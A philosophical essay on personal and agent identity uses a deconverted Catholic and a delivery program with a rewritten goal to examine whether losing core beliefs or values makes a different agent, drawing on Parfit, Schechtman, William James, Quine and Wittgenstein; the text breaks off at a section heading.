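# Whether a Change in Fundamental Beliefs or Values Makes a Different Agent

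## What it means to be the same agent

Some philosophers hold that an agent's most basic beliefs and values make it the agent it is, so replacing them produces a different agent. Others hold that the same agent continues with new beliefs and values, much as a house remains the same house after it is rewired. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of personal identity, but it also matters for what a person owes after a conversion and for what engineers do when they rewrite a machine's goals. Much of it depends on what people mean by "the same", and two cases show how many things they can mean.

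Ruth is forty-five and has been a devout Catholic since childhood. Her faith shapes how she spends her Sundays and a tenth of her income, and what she expects to happen when she dies. It is also why she stayed in a difficult marriage. Over one winter she stops believing. She has had no illness or injury, and her memory is intact. By spring she still remembers every prayer but can no longer say any of them sincerely.

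The other case is a program that plans deliveries for a wholesaler. Its configuration file sets one goal, to minimize delivery costs, and the program plans routes, books drivers and arranges dates with customers accordingly. At midnight an engineer stops the program, replaces that goal with delivering as early as possible whatever the cost, and restarts it. It still has its maps, its records and every date it arranged the day before.

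### Agents, beliefs, values and goals

An agent, in the broad sense that covers both Ruth and the delivery program, takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions that will bring about some outcomes and not others. Whether the program believes or wants anything in the way Ruth does is a separate question. In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers calls programs that produce text "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", and these terms can be used for the delivery program too.

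A belief represents how things are, and it is wrong if things are otherwise. Ruth's belief that God hears her is an example, as is the program's record that a bridge is shut. A value is a standing view of what is good or worth caring about, and it need not specify an action. Ruth values honesty all day, mostly without acting on it. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals as a means to something else. Ruth once learned some Latin to follow the old Mass, and she went to Mass to be close to God. Learning Latin was an instrumental goal, while closeness to God was, so far as she ever asked herself, a final one. When an agent loses a final goal, it no longer has a reason to pursue the instrumental goals that served only that goal, whereas Ruth could have dropped the Latin and kept everything else.

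Here, "commitment" means any belief, value or goal that an agent relies on in deciding what to do. In practice, these can depend on one another. Ruth first lost only a belief, but the value she placed on prayer and her goal of being close to God depended on it, and she soon lost those too. The program lost a goal but no beliefs, so its map is as accurate as before.

We can ask whether Ruth in spring is the same agent as Ruth in autumn, or whether the program is the same agent on Tuesday as on Monday. Each question can be about numerical identity, qualitative identity, characterization or practical sameness, and the answers may differ between Ruth and the program.

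### Numerical identity

Numerical identity is being one and the same individual. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains it with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If he paints one red, it no longer looks as it did, but it is still the same ball. The essay *Identity & identities* describes numerical identity as the relation that each thing has to itself and to nothing else, and notes that A and B must share all their properties if they are identical.

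To ask whether an agent is the same over time is to ask whether the earlier agent still exists. Eric Olson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, separates this from the question of how anyone finds out. Fingerprints may rightly convince a court that the accused is the burglar, yet a person could survive without fingers, and a stranger could have the same prints. A similar distinction applies to values. If a colleague came back from holiday with every opinion reversed, one might briefly suspect a twin. One would then be treating his old opinions as evidence of who he is, which leaves open whether holding them is any part of being him.

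Most accounts would count Ruth as the same agent. Some philosophers tie her existence to her body or to the living organism, and both have survived the change. The majority, in a tradition that runs from Locke to Parfit, tie it to some psychological relation between the earlier and later person, and she has kept her memories, her skills and most of her opinions.

It is harder to say what counts as the agent in the program's case. If the agent is the running process, one agent ended at midnight and another began, and this would have happened even if the engineer had re-entered the old goal. If the agent is the installed software together with its records, the same agent ran before and after the restart. For language models, Chalmers favours something closer to the second answer. He holds that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract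 model or the hardware. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise the character of an AI system, mentions six places where one might draw the boundary of such a system, including its weights (the numbers that training fixes), a single running instance, and its character. A new line in a configuration file does not change the weights but may well change the character.

### Qualitative identity

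Qualitative identity is likeness. Parfit uses the term for exact likeness, such as that between himself and a perfect replica. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity treats it as a matter of degree, so a poodle and a Great Dane share some of it because both are dogs. The looser sense is more useful here, since nobody is exactly as she was a week ago. An individual can become much less like its earlier self and still exist, as a ball does when it is painted a different color.

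How similar an agent is before and after a change depends on what one compares. The program's files differ from yesterday's by one line, and a technician comparing them would call them almost identical. But its behaviour has reversed, and it now sends half-empty vans at dawn to customers it used to keep waiting until Friday. Ruth might be the opposite case. If she keeps attending Mass for her mother's sake, a neighbour could see no difference for years, while to Ruth most of what she does on a Sunday has become a performance. There is no obvious way to combine these comparisons into a single score.

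### Characterization

Some features seem to matter more than others to who someone is, regardless of how much they add to overall similarity. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman calls the question of which beliefs, values, desires and other psychological features make a person who she is the "characterization question". A confused adolescent who knows her history but asks "Who am I?" is asking this question, whereas an amnesiac who asks it wants to learn her history. Schechtman contrasts this with the "reidentification question", which concerns numerical identity over time, and complains that analytic philosophers have treated reidentification as the only real question.

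Tim Bayne (2000), reviewing *The Constitution of Selves*, could not find a reading of the characterization question that satisfied him. He took it to be at least partly about which features are truly a person's own and which are hers only superficially, like the things she does in a rage or under hypnosis. Olson's account is more subjective. He holds that a person's identity in this sense consists of the properties she takes to define her, whether or not she has them. A man convinced that he is Napoleon, for example, may define himself by being an emperor.

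Oliver Black, in *What makes me the person I am*, thinks people can be wrong about what defines them. What he calls a person's "defining properties" are those the person would have to mention in a full answer to "Who am I?". A man might think of himself as a family man and be fond of his family, but always put his career first and forget his children's birthdays. Being a family man does not define him, even though he thinks of himself as one.

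Black thinks a person's defining properties are closely connected to their purposes. Being a devout Catholic, for example, gives someone a reason to go to church regularly, and having that purpose is probably part of being devout. Devotion may also cause a new purpose, such as a trip to Rome. He pictures a person's reasons either as a hierarchy resting on ultimate ends or as a web, with the defining properties usually near the foundation or the centre. He does not offer this as a definition, and he gives a good counterexample. The desire to stay alive lies near the foundation of most people's reasons, but hardly anyone would mention it in explaining who they are.

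Ruth has lost a defining property on any of these readings. Olson's and Black's accounts give different answers about the program. The program does not regard any property as defining it, so on Olson's account the question does not apply. On Black's account, its stated goal was as close to the foundation of its reasons as anything could be, which suggests that the engineer changed who it is about as thoroughly as anyone could. But the example of staying alive also applies here, because a feature can underlie everything an agent does without being part of who the agent is.

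### Practical sameness

Other people often have the more mundane question of whether to hold the agent to its old promises, blame it for old wrongs and trust it as before. Suppose that in the autumn Ruth borrowed two thousand pounds from her sister, promised at a baptism to help bring up her nephew in the faith, and agreed to teach the parish's catechism class. In spring, no longer a believer, she still owes the money. The promise about her nephew is harder, because she could now keep it only by pretending. The priest would be sensible to find someone else to teach the class. Ruth can therefore count as the same agent when the question is whether she owes a debt, but not when it is whether to trust her as before.

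Philosophers have usually thought that responsibility, compensation and concern for one's own future require numerical identity. But Schechtman instead ties them to characterization: the less an action flowed from features central to someone's character, the less she may be responsible for it. Bayne objects that she must first have done the action. Someone who acted under hypnosis, for example, may not be accountable for what she did, but blaming her for something she did not do at all is probably a mistake. Schechtman also holds that people make themselves who they are by forming their experiences into a story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* raises a related objection, that someone must last long enough to have the experiences before she can form them into a story.

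According to Marek Gurba's *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (2023), Olson and David Shoemaker separate identity from ethics more sharply. They argue that numerical identity is irrelevant to responsibility and self-concern, since an individual's persistence might be biological while psychological continuity is what matters morally. Gurba argues against them that any account of persistence has ethical implications. Bayne's objection seems right, at least for ordinary blame, since Ruth's neighbour is not to blame for a lie Ruth told, however closely the two women resemble each other.

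Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, draw a legal distinction that is useful for the program. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI system to a human who answers for it, while "thick" identity sorts such systems into persistent units with stable and coherent goals. They want thick identity because a penalty deters only if it sets back the goals of the agent it falls on. The program's thin identity did not change at midnight, since the wholesaler still answers for every date it set. But a unit with a different goal seems to have replaced the earlier one, which matters for thick identity. A fine that would have deterred the cost-cutter would have little effect on a program instructed to ignore cost.

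### "She is a different person now"

Ruth's friends will probably say that she is not the same person. People who say this almost never mean that there are two people, though it can sound that way. Parfit considers the remark that a man is no longer the same person after his accident, and finds that it involves both numerical and qualitative identity. The remark is about *him*, one individual throughout, and it means that his character has changed. If it meant that he was now a different individual, it would be a contradiction. Similarly, Parfit says he may believe that he will not be the same person after his marriage, but this does not mean that he will die when he marries.

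For a thing to change, it must exist both before and after the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* uses the example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another. The pan has changed because the same pan had both temperatures. If a cook replaces a cold pan with a hot one, no pan has become hotter. Olson applies this to a woman he calls Baffles, whose memory or character alters drastically. Anyone who says she is a different person from before assumes that she existed before and was otherwise. In an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he distinguishes the question of whether she is the same person from the question of whether she still exists. He answers no to the first and yes to the second, because she has to exist in order to be different.

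That settles what the phrase ordinarily means, but not whether Ruth survived the winter, since someone could use the words literally and be right. Also, whatever lasted from autumn to spring may not have been the agent. A student can stop being a student and go on existing, as Olson notes, and philosophers disagree about whether a person could stop being a person and go on existing. Someone might therefore say that a single human being was one agent in the autumn and another by spring.

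### The weak and the strong constitutive view

On the constitutive view, some of an agent's commitments make it the agent it is. In a weak form of the view, those commitments determine what the agent is like. Without her faith, Ruth is no longer the sort of agent she was, and this is a deeper change than a new job or a change in taste. In a strong form, losing those commitments ends the agent, and whatever continues in the same body or on the same computer is a different agent. Parfit mentions a general version of the strong form, on which certain kinds of qualitative change destroy numerical identity. If he underwent such a change, it might be true that he had ceased to exist and that the resulting person was someone else.

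The idea is not absurd, because some things do become different things when they change. Parfit compares a butterfly with a painting. A Camberwell Beauty is the same organism as an egg, a caterpillar, a chrysalis and a butterfly. But an artist who repaints his self-portrait as a portrait of his father has destroyed the self-portrait, even though the two pictures look more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly do. Whether something survives a change therefore depends on what kind of thing it is, not on the size of the change. The strong form amounts to the claim that agents are like paintings in this respect.

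Arguments for the weak form are easily mistaken for arguments for the strong one. Someone might argue, for example, that Ruth's faith made her who she was, so now that she has lost it, Ruth is gone. The premise is plausible as an answer to the characterization question, but the conclusion is about numerical identity and does not follow without a further premise. Black shows that a property can define someone without being one he needs in order to exist. Being an artist may define a man who might never have become one, while his genetic code, which he perhaps could not have lacked, is unlikely to appear in his answer to "Who am I?". Black does allow that a gradual, overlapping change of defining properties may be part of what makes an old man numerically the same person as a young boy. But he thinks that saying a radical change makes someone a numerically different person is either hyperbole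 or a revision of what we mean by a person.

Schechtman makes the same diagnosis of the wider literature, where considerations about characterization enter discussions of reidentification without being recognised. People can also make the reverse mistake, concluding from the fact that Ruth is still alive that her faith was only ever a detail about her. Each argument for the constitutive view therefore needs checking for the point at which "who she is" changes its meaning. An argument for the strong form needs the further premise that an agent is the kind of thing that cannot outlast certain of its commitments, and some independent reason to believe that premise.

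## William James on "me", "mine" and the centre of a person's energy

A man may say that his temper is "me" but his car is only "mine". The American psychologist and philosopher William James built an account of the self around this difference in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), and twelve years later he used a related idea to explain religious conversion. Because he set out to describe what people feel and do, his account bears most directly on the weak constitutive view. It is harder to tell whether it supports the strong view.

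### "Me" and "mine"

Chapter X of the *Principles* begins with the "empirical self", which is everything a person is tempted to call "me". James finds it hard to separate this from what is only "mine". People can feel as strongly about their children, their reputation and the things they have made as about their own bodies, and they retaliate in the same way when someone attacks them. Even the body can seem to be only "mine", since some people have thought of theirs as clothing, or as a prison they would be glad to leave.

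A person may also treat the same object as part of "me" at one time, as merely "mine" at another, and later as nothing to do with her. Ruth's parish choir could have gone through all three stages. At twenty she would have taken a joke about the choir as a joke about her. At forty it was just a choir she belonged to. This spring she reads about its concert in the local paper as she would read about any other choir's.

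For James, a man's self in the widest sense is the sum of all that he can call his, including his yacht and his bank account. James includes these things because their owner feels triumphant when they prosper and dejected when they fail, though more strongly about some things than others.

James thinks a man identifies himself with his body because he loves it, rather than loving it because it is part of him. On his account, the word "my" means this kind of interest, and whatever attracts it is thereby part of the person. A person's body, the approval of others and his own mental powers attract it first, because a creature indifferent to them would not have survived. Other things come to attract it by association.

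If that is right, no belief is part of a person because of its content alone. Ruth's belief that God exists was part of her. If a colleague of hers held much the same belief but thought about it only when he ticked "Christian" on a census form every ten years, it would be "mine" to him but not part of "me".

### The material, social and spiritual selves

The material self, one of three parts into which James divides the empirical self, starts with the body and extends to clothes, family, home and property. He thinks most people would hesitate to choose between a beautiful body always dressed in shabby clothes and an ugly one always dressed well. Property is most intimately ours when we have put our labour into it. Someone who loses a lifetime's collection of insects, or a long manuscript, regrets no longer having the use of it and also feels partly annihilated.

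The social self is the recognition a person gets from others. Strictly, he has as many social selves as there are people who carry an image of him, but in practice he has roughly one for each group whose opinion he cares about. A boy who is demure with his parents may swear like a pirate among his friends. Some commitments belong to a particular social self. A priest or a doctor would think it dishonourable to leave a city that has cholera, though a layman could leave. A retired doctor would presumably find it easier to go, even if his opinions about cholera and courage had not changed.

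The spiritual self consists of a person's mental faculties and dispositions, such as the ability to argue, moral sensibility, conscience and will. James considered these the most lasting and intimate part of the self, and wrote that "only when these are altered is a man said to be *alienatus a se*", or estranged from himself.

This is as close as the chapter comes to the constitutive view, but it is not very close. James is reporting how people talk, and he has dispositions in mind more than particular beliefs. Ruth, for example, could lose her faith and keep the conscience she acquired with it. A man must also presumably still exist to be estranged from himself.

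James ranks the spiritual self above the others, and says that a man ought to give up friends, reputation, property and even life to keep it. This advice seems to assume that losing one's spiritual self is different from dying. A man who recants to avoid martyrdom may live for another thirty years and be ashamed throughout. On the strong constitutive view, he would cease to exist whether he recanted or died for his beliefs, and it is hard to see who would be ashamed during those thirty years.

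James also looked within the spiritual self for a more central part, the one that seems to accept or reject whatever comes to mind. When he examined his own experience, he could distinctly detect only small bodily movements, mostly in the head and throat. His eyeballs shifted as he attended to things, and his throat closed when he hesitated. He admitted that this might not be true of everyone, and that he might also be obscurely feeling something more. But in his summary at the end of the chapter, he still described the nucleus of the "me" as the body as one feels it at the time, which places a person's deepest convictions further from the centre.

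### Choosing which self to be

James says that nobody can be everything he would like to be. He would gladly be both a millionaire and a saint, but the work of one would interfere with the work of the other. A person therefore has to pick one self on which to "stake his salvation", and the others become unreal to him, so that failing at them no longer hurts. James had staked everything on being a psychologist, so he was mortified when others knew more psychology but content to know no Greek. Similarly, the second-best boxer in the world may be ashamed because he has set himself to beat the one man who can beat him, while a puny man whom anyone could beat doesn't mind.

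He expresses this as a fraction:

Self-esteem = success ÷ pretensions

"Pretensions" are what a person backs himself to be or do. Suppose, with numbers that are not James's, that a scholar wants to excel at both psychology and Greek, and rates himself eight out of ten in psychology and zero in Greek. His self-esteem is then 8/20, or 0.4. If he worked at Greek until he rated himself eight in that too, it would rise to 16/20, or 0.8. If he stopped caring about Greek instead, it would be 8/10, which is also 0.8, without his learning any Greek. The arithmetic has limits, since the ratio is undefined for a person with no pretensions.

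On James's account, people can give up part of themselves and be glad of it. James mentions a man who lost every penny in the American Civil War, rolled in the dust, and said he had not felt so free and happy since he was born. The Stoics similarly recommended that people stop regarding anything outside their control as part of themselves. In these cases, the person who gives something up is also the one who feels the relief.

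It is different when someone fails at the self he has staked everything on. James says of the second-best boxer that in his own eyes it is as if he did not exist, then adds that "indeed he is not". Nobody would take this literally, as the boxer is alive and miserable. But it shows how easily we can go from describing how much something matters to a person to saying that he does not exist.

James also considers people who change their religion, including a Catholic who becomes a freethinker. Such a person gives up the good opinion of his family and friends, and the thought of some better judge who would approve sustains him. For James, the highest such judge is God. This makes Ruth's position worse than that of most people who defy their families, because she no longer believes in the judge she would once have appealed to.

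### The "I" that knows and the "Me" that is known

The distinction between "me" and "mine" is about which things a person counts as herself. James separately distinguishes the "Me", the whole empirical person as an object of thought, from the "I", the thought that knows it. When Ruth remembers her confirmation, the nervous girl in the white dress belongs to the Me, and the present act of remembering her is the I.

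In James's account, the I is only the present thought, which soon gives way to another. Many philosophers have supposed that the I must be a soul, or something else that lasts as long as the person does. James does not claim to disprove this, but he thinks a soul adds nothing to the explanation of what we experience. Without a lasting I, he has to explain why a person feels that she is the same from one day to the next.

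James thinks this feeling depends on resemblance and continuity. When someone remembers her own past experiences, they come with a certain "warmth and intimacy", a trace of how her body and her thinking felt at the time. They also shade into one another and into the present without much of a gap. James compares this to a rancher picking out the cattle with his brand at the spring round-up. If Peter and Paul wake up in the same bed, Peter can easily tell which of last night's thoughts were his, because Paul's seem cold by comparison. Our parents' stories about our infancy seem cold too. We may believe every word, but we don't blush for what the child said and did, because we cannot remember how it felt.

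James himself points out a problem with the comparison. A rancher brands a cow because he already owns it, so the comparison seems to need an owner as well as a brand. James answers that each thought takes over, or "appropriates", the one before it, along with everything the earlier thought had appropriated.

Suppose Ruth has three successive thoughts, A, B and C. In A she decides to ring her sister. B includes an awareness of A as her own thought, and C includes the same awareness of B. A is gone by the time C occurs, but Ruth still regards the decision as hers because C includes B, which included A. Nothing has to last from A to C for her to do so. James compares the thoughts to a series of herdsmen, each of whom inherits the cattle the moment the previous one dies, so the herd always has an owner although no owner lasts long.

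The implications for numerical identity are less clear. James allows that a feeling of sameness could be mistaken, which suggests he is only explaining why people judge that they are the same. But he also says that the only identity to be found is resemblance within a continuous stream of feeling, and that past and present selves are the same only so far as they resemble and continue each other. They may be one self in some respects and several in others. On this second reading, there may be no single answer to whether Ruth is the same, only a list of the respects in which she is.

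### Alterations of the self

Everything in the Me changes eventually, including the feeling of one's own body. The identity a person finds in it is therefore only "relative". The Me shifts slowly, and something always carries over. According to James, memory carries over most reliably. However different a man is from the youth he once was, both look back on the same childhood.

James also imagines a much more abrupt change, in which a man's bodily and spiritual habits all change overnight but his memory remains intact. The man would feel and say that he was a changed person, and he might disown his former self and take a new name. Ruth's case is somewhat similar, although she has changed much less. James's example suggests that a large enough change in someone's dispositions can disturb their sense of being the same person even if they have forgotten nothing.

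One patient described in the chapter found that other people looked flat, like figures cut out of paper, and that his own voice seemed to come from far away. He felt that a new being was inside him and that his old self was indifferent to its sufferings. "I was another," he wrote. James says that in such cases it is as certain that the I is unaltered as that the Me is changed. James means only that the patient's present thought still takes in both the old Me and the new one, not that some inner self survives.

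In other cases people lose their memories. Mary Reynolds, a melancholy and reserved young woman in Pennsylvania, woke from a long sleep in 1811 without recognising her family. She was now cheerful and sociable, and had no fear of the local bears, which she took for black hogs. Five weeks later she woke in her former state, with no memory of the interval. She alternated between the two states for fifteen or sixteen years and then remained in the second. Since her memory and temperament changed together, we cannot tell from her case which matters more.

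The case of Ansel Bourne is more helpful. Bourne was a Rhode Island carpenter who converted from atheism to Christianity shortly before he was thirty and became a travelling preacher. In January 1887 he withdrew $551 from a bank in Providence and disappeared. Two months later a shopkeeper in Norristown, Pennsylvania, known as A. J. Brown, woke up in a fright, said he was Ansel Bourne, and asked where he was. In 1890 James had him hypnotised. Under hypnosis he remembered his life as Brown but did not recognise his wife. Attempts to join the two sets of memories failed, and James concluded that there were still "two distinct personal selves" in one man.

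But Brown had gone regularly to church in Norristown, and had once given what his hearers thought was a good address at a prayer meeting. James thought he was little more than a shrunken, dejected version of Bourne. So the change that James counted as producing a second self interrupted the man's memory but seems to have left his religion in place. James mentions Bourne's earlier conversion from atheism to Christianity only as an event in his life. One case can't prove much, but this one suggests that James paid more attention to memory than to commitments when counting selves.

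### The centre of personal energy

James (1902) discusses changes of belief more directly in his lectures on conversion in *The Varieties of Religious Experience*. He says that a person's ideas form groups, each organized around an aim. While the person attends to one group, the others may be completely absent from their mind.

James's example is a President of the United States who goes camping. His political worries disappear, and the habits of an outdoorsman replace those of office. People who had met him only at work would hardly know him for the same person. People don't usually call this a transformation, because he will soon return to work. But if he never went back, and political concerns never dominated his thinking again, he would be "for practical intents and purposes a permanently transformed being".

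The President who will go home and the one who will not might do and think exactly the same things on their first afternoon by the lake. For James, the second case is a transformation because the old aims don't return. This makes it somewhat difficult to say that the second President has become a new agent. If the new agent was there on the first afternoon, then who was by the lake seems to depend on what happens weeks later.

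A defender of the strong view could reply that a President on holiday still has his political commitments, since he would start packing if a telegram brought news of a war. On this view, the old agent ends when such a telegram would no longer make him pack. The reply is reasonable, but it goes beyond the example, which is about which aims occupy the man and for how long.

The groups of ideas can also coexist while only one has much influence. A President who is proud of his office may sometimes wonder, perhaps sincerely, whether a woodcutter has the better life, but he does nothing about it, and the thought stays at the edge of his mind. James contrasts this thought with "the group of ideas to which he devotes himself, and from which he works", which is the habitual centre of the man's personal energy. In a religious conversion, previously peripheral religious ideas become central.

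Ideas can become central without anything so dramatic. As a youth, James heard his father read aloud from a newspaper about Lord Gifford's will, which left money for a series of lectures. The news seemed as remote to him as the planet Mars. Years later he was giving those lectures and devoting all his energy to them. An idea is central in this sense when it moves a person to act. This is different from entrenchment, which is how reluctant she is to give up a belief when she has to give up some belief.

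James does not think psychology can explain why a particular idea takes hold when it does. He compares the mind to a building whose supports have gradually weakened. Habit may hold the old arrangement of ideas in place for a while, until a shock brings it down and the parts settle into a more stable one. Much of the weakening can happen without the person noticing.

The French philosopher Jouffroy lost his faith in this way. In a passage James quotes, Jouffroy says his mind had gradually drifted away from Christianity, and that his scruples and attachments had kept him from admitting it to himself. He had long ceased to be a Christian, but would have been horrified at the suggestion and thought it slander. James calls his eventual discovery of the change a "counter-conversion".

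For a time, Jouffroy was wrong about what he believed. If a person is defined by the properties he takes to define him, as Olson holds, Jouffroy's Christianity still defined him during this period, though in James's terms it may already have lost its place at the centre of his energy. The case is also awkward for the strong view, because if the change produced a new agent, that agent spent some time honestly believing he was the old one, and no one around him noticed the change either. It matters less that nobody could date the change, since an agent could end gradually.

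### Converts who felt like someone else

Some converts describe their conversion as we would expect if the strong view were true. Alphonse Ratisbonne, a freethinking French Jew, became a Catholic in 1842 after seeing a vision of the Virgin in a church in Rome. Afterwards he did not know whether he was Alphonse or someone else. He believed himself "another me", and he looked for himself but could not find himself. Protestant theologians had made a doctrine of such experiences. The Puritan Joseph Alleine called the true convert "a new creature", and Jonathan Edwards held that divine grace gives people perceptions of an entirely different kind from any they had before.

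James accepts that the experiences are real, but he doubts the doctrine that converts receive a new nature. He would expect to see some sign of a new nature, and he finds none. As a group, converts are indistinguishable from other people, and some of the unconverted are better than some of the converted. Even the signs that believers in the doctrine cite, such as lasting patience and freedom from self-love, occur in people who have never had a religious crisis, and outside Christianity.

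This is a good argument against the claim that converts are a new *kind* of person. It does not show that each convert is the same individual as before, since James would find the same thing if each had become a different individual of the same ordinary kind. He says a little later that in the most thorough conversions "the man is born anew", which one could read either way.

The psychologist Edwin Starbuck's research gives a better reason for doubt. Starbuck compared ordinary adolescence with conversion among young people from evangelical families. Both usually happened between the ages of fourteen and seventeen, and both involved brooding, a sense of sin or imperfection, and eventually relief. The converts' distress was more intense, but it lasted only about a fifth as long. James accepts Starbuck's conclusion that conversions of this common kind are a normal part of growing up. If these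 converts are new agents, then most adults are probably different agents from the children they used to be.

Ratisbonne's story also counts against a literal reading of what he said. He remembers leaving a café that day and going into the church to look around. After the vision he shudders at the sins he committed before it. To repent of them, he must regard the earlier man's actions as his own, which is what James meant by appropriation.

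### Parts of the self and essential parts

These ideas suggest a rough test for whether someone holds a belief as "me" or as "mine". If the belief is part of her, she will take an attack on it as an attack on herself, and she will feel diminished if she loses it. By this test, Ruth's faith would have been part of her, but her opinion that the parish should sell its hall would not.

But James thinks a person can give up even the things that pass. He says that what we love in loving ourselves is always "superficial, transient, liable to be taken up or dropped at will", at least compared with bare consciousness. "At will" is surely too strong for a case like Ruth's. *The Varieties of Religious Experience* is more careful, and says that we cannot simply create a belief when everything we perceive contradicts it. Still, in both books "me" differs from "mine" mainly in how hard it is to let go.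 James does not say what gives a person the authority to disown one of her own attitudes, a question that Harry Frankfurt later took up in his work on identification.

Hayman (2010), in *Personal Identity as a Social Concept*, reads James as saying that possessions are part of the self but not essential to it in the way that the spiritual self is. This reading is the most favourable to the constitutive view, because it gives a person's character a special status. But "essential" could mean either that the spiritual self matters most or that the person could not exist without it, and James's ranking of the selves supports only the first meaning.

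Hayman also thinks that James includes too much. He is not tempted to call his home, his clothes or even his family "me", and thinks they matter to him because they reflect his personality. Hayman does not apply this to beliefs, but one could. Perhaps Ruth's faith expressed her loyalty and her need for order without being part of her, so that losing it was more like losing the use of a language than losing a limb. That seems to understate her loss, since the faith also shaped her character.

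Hayman favours a flexible concept of personal identity that fits the needs and practices of a person's society. He criticises Robert Nozick for suggesting, on one interpretation, that each individual decides what counts as her continuing, and he uses James's social selves to show how much other people contribute to a person's identity. The priest's image of Ruth and her mother's image of her are both part of who she is in this sense, and she cannot change either by herself. But both would be images of Ruth whether or not she had kept her faith.

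The strong view might still use one part of James's account. If there is no soul, and the I is only a passing thought, nothing holds a person together over time except the way each thought appropriates earlier ones. A change of values could in principle break this connection. Ruth might come to remember her religious years as coldly as the stories her mother tells about her infancy, and James would then expect her to feel that those years had happened to someone else. So far this has not happened, and she still blushes at what she once told a divorced friend about the sanctity of marriage.

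## What makes a belief core or peripheral

Someone who thinks that Ruth's faith made her the agent she was has to say what set it apart from her other beliefs, such as that 7 + 5 = 12. Calling her faith fundamental doesn't set it apart if "fundamental" means hard to give up, because Ruth gave up her faith over one winter, and it is hard to imagine what could make her stop believing that 7 + 5 = 12.

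Or take a pacifist who believes killing is wrong even in war, and who left a well-paid job when his firm took on a defence contract. He also reads the other side, and a history of a massacre that foreign troops could have stopped has shaken him. He admits another book like it might change his mind. If it did, his friends would say he had changed a great deal. If he somehow discovered that 7 + 5 is 13, he would be astonished and have to correct many of his calculations, but nobody would think him a different sort of person.

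### Four measures of centrality

People who call a belief central may mean that it would take a lot to make the person who holds it give it up. They may mean that many of her other beliefs and goals would have to change if it did. They may mean that it often determines what she does. Or they may mean that she endorses it as her own, so that if asked, she would say she wants to be someone who believes or cares about this.

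These measures often agree, which is probably why people rarely separate them, but any of them can be high while another is low. A man may never give up his belief that he once saw a ghost on his grandmother's stairs, though nothing else he believes depends on it. Every later figure in a club treasurer's ledger depends on the opening balance, but she would readily correct that balance if she found a missing receipt. A gambler who goes out every night to win back his losses acts on a goal he hates having. The family man in Black's example, who forgets his children's birthdays, endorses a value that has little influence on what he does.

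James called ideas central when a person works from them, so he was measuring influence on action. Psychologists who study values often use a measure closer to endorsement. Bardi and Goodwin's *Dual Route to Value Change* describes values as central aspects of the self and says that people have some choice about their values but not about their needs. Someone can decide to care less about ambition, for example, but not to be less hungry. Beliefs are harder to choose than values. Ruth might wish in spring that she still believed in God, but wishing would not bring the belief back.

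Here, a core belief is one that much else in the agent depends on, and a peripheral belief is one that can change with little effect on the rest. These definitions leave open whether an agent's core beliefs are the ones that make it the agent it is.

### Quine's web of belief

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known account of why some beliefs are harder to change than others. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he compares everything we think we know to a field of force that meets experience only at its edges. Philosophers usually call this picture the web of belief. When an experience conflicts with the web, some belief in it has to change, but the experience does not determine which one.

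It follows that we can keep believing any statement, whatever happens, if we change enough of our other beliefs. A man who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees only wooden ones there could insist that he is hallucinating. It also follows that we could give up any statement. Quine points out that people have proposed giving up even the law of excluded middle (that either a statement or its negation is true) to simplify quantum mechanics.

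Quine places the belief about Elm Street near the edge because certain experiences would lead us to revise it and a few related beliefs, and leave everything else alone. He places statements of logic, theoretical physics and ontology (the theory of what exists) nearer the centre, by which he means only that no particular experience bears on them much more than any other does. Changing them would disturb much of our system of beliefs, and we tend to disturb it as little as possible. In Quine's account, then, we resist revising a belief largely because other beliefs depend on it.

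This works well for arithmetic, but a belief can be central by Quine's own definition even if no other beliefs depend on it. Someone might believe that a creator made the universe and has ignored it ever since. No experience bears on this belief in particular, so it belongs near the centre, yet she could give it up without having to change any of her other beliefs.

Ruth's belief in God was similarly distant from experience, but far more depended on it. Even a hundred unanswered prayers would not have refuted it, which may be why she cannot name the event that ended it. Quine compares physical objects to the gods of Homer. People posit both to make sense of experience, and he believes in physical objects because that posit has worked better. By his measure, the belief Ruth gave up was fairly central to her web of beliefs.

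It does not follow that she gave up something that made her who she was. Quine is describing what "we" know, and Ruth and her priest have mostly the same beliefs at the centre of their webs. His claim that every belief is revisable does not count against the strong constitutive view either. A defender of that view can agree that Ruth was able to lose her faith, but hold that the agent who remained afterwards was no longer Ruth.

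### Wittgenstein's hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that some beliefs stay fixed for a different reason, which is that other inquiries depend on them. In notes from the last year and a half of his life, which his executors published as *On Certainty* (1969), he responded to G. E. Moore, who had claimed to know that he had two hands and that the earth had existed long before his birth. Wittgenstein thought "know" was the wrong word, because nobody finds such things out or checks them. A historian who asks when two kings signed a treaty takes it for granted that the earth is more than a hundred years old. If she doubted that, she would have no way to date the treaty or anything else. He compared such propositions to hinges, which have to stay in place for a door to turn.

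For Quine, even the most central belief is tested against experience along with the rest of the web. A hinge, in Wittgenstein's sense, has never been tested itself, because it is part of what makes testing possible. Some readers conclude that hinges are better seen as part of how people act than as beliefs. Wittgenstein thought hinges could change, though, and compared them to a riverbed, which guides the water and slowly shifts.

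One of Wittgenstein's examples of a certainty in *On Certainty* was that nobody had ever been to the moon. The notes were published in 1969, the year people first landed there. People who had grown up certain that no one could go to the moon had to give up that certainty, and doing so didn't change who they were.

A more general difficulty is that almost everyone shares the same hinges, so they cannot distinguish one agent from another. An agent still might not survive losing all of them. Someone who doubted that the earth existed yesterday, or that her words meant what they had meant a moment ago, might be unable to form any plan. But then we would say that the agent had ended because no agent remained. The constitutive view is about cases in which an agent remains and the question is whether it is the same one.

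A few hinges are more personal, such as a person's belief about their own name. Wittgenstein wonders what he could rely on if he were wrong about his. Ansel Bourne was wrong about his name for two months in Norristown, but he could still rely on enough other beliefs to keep a shop.

### Rokeach's ranking

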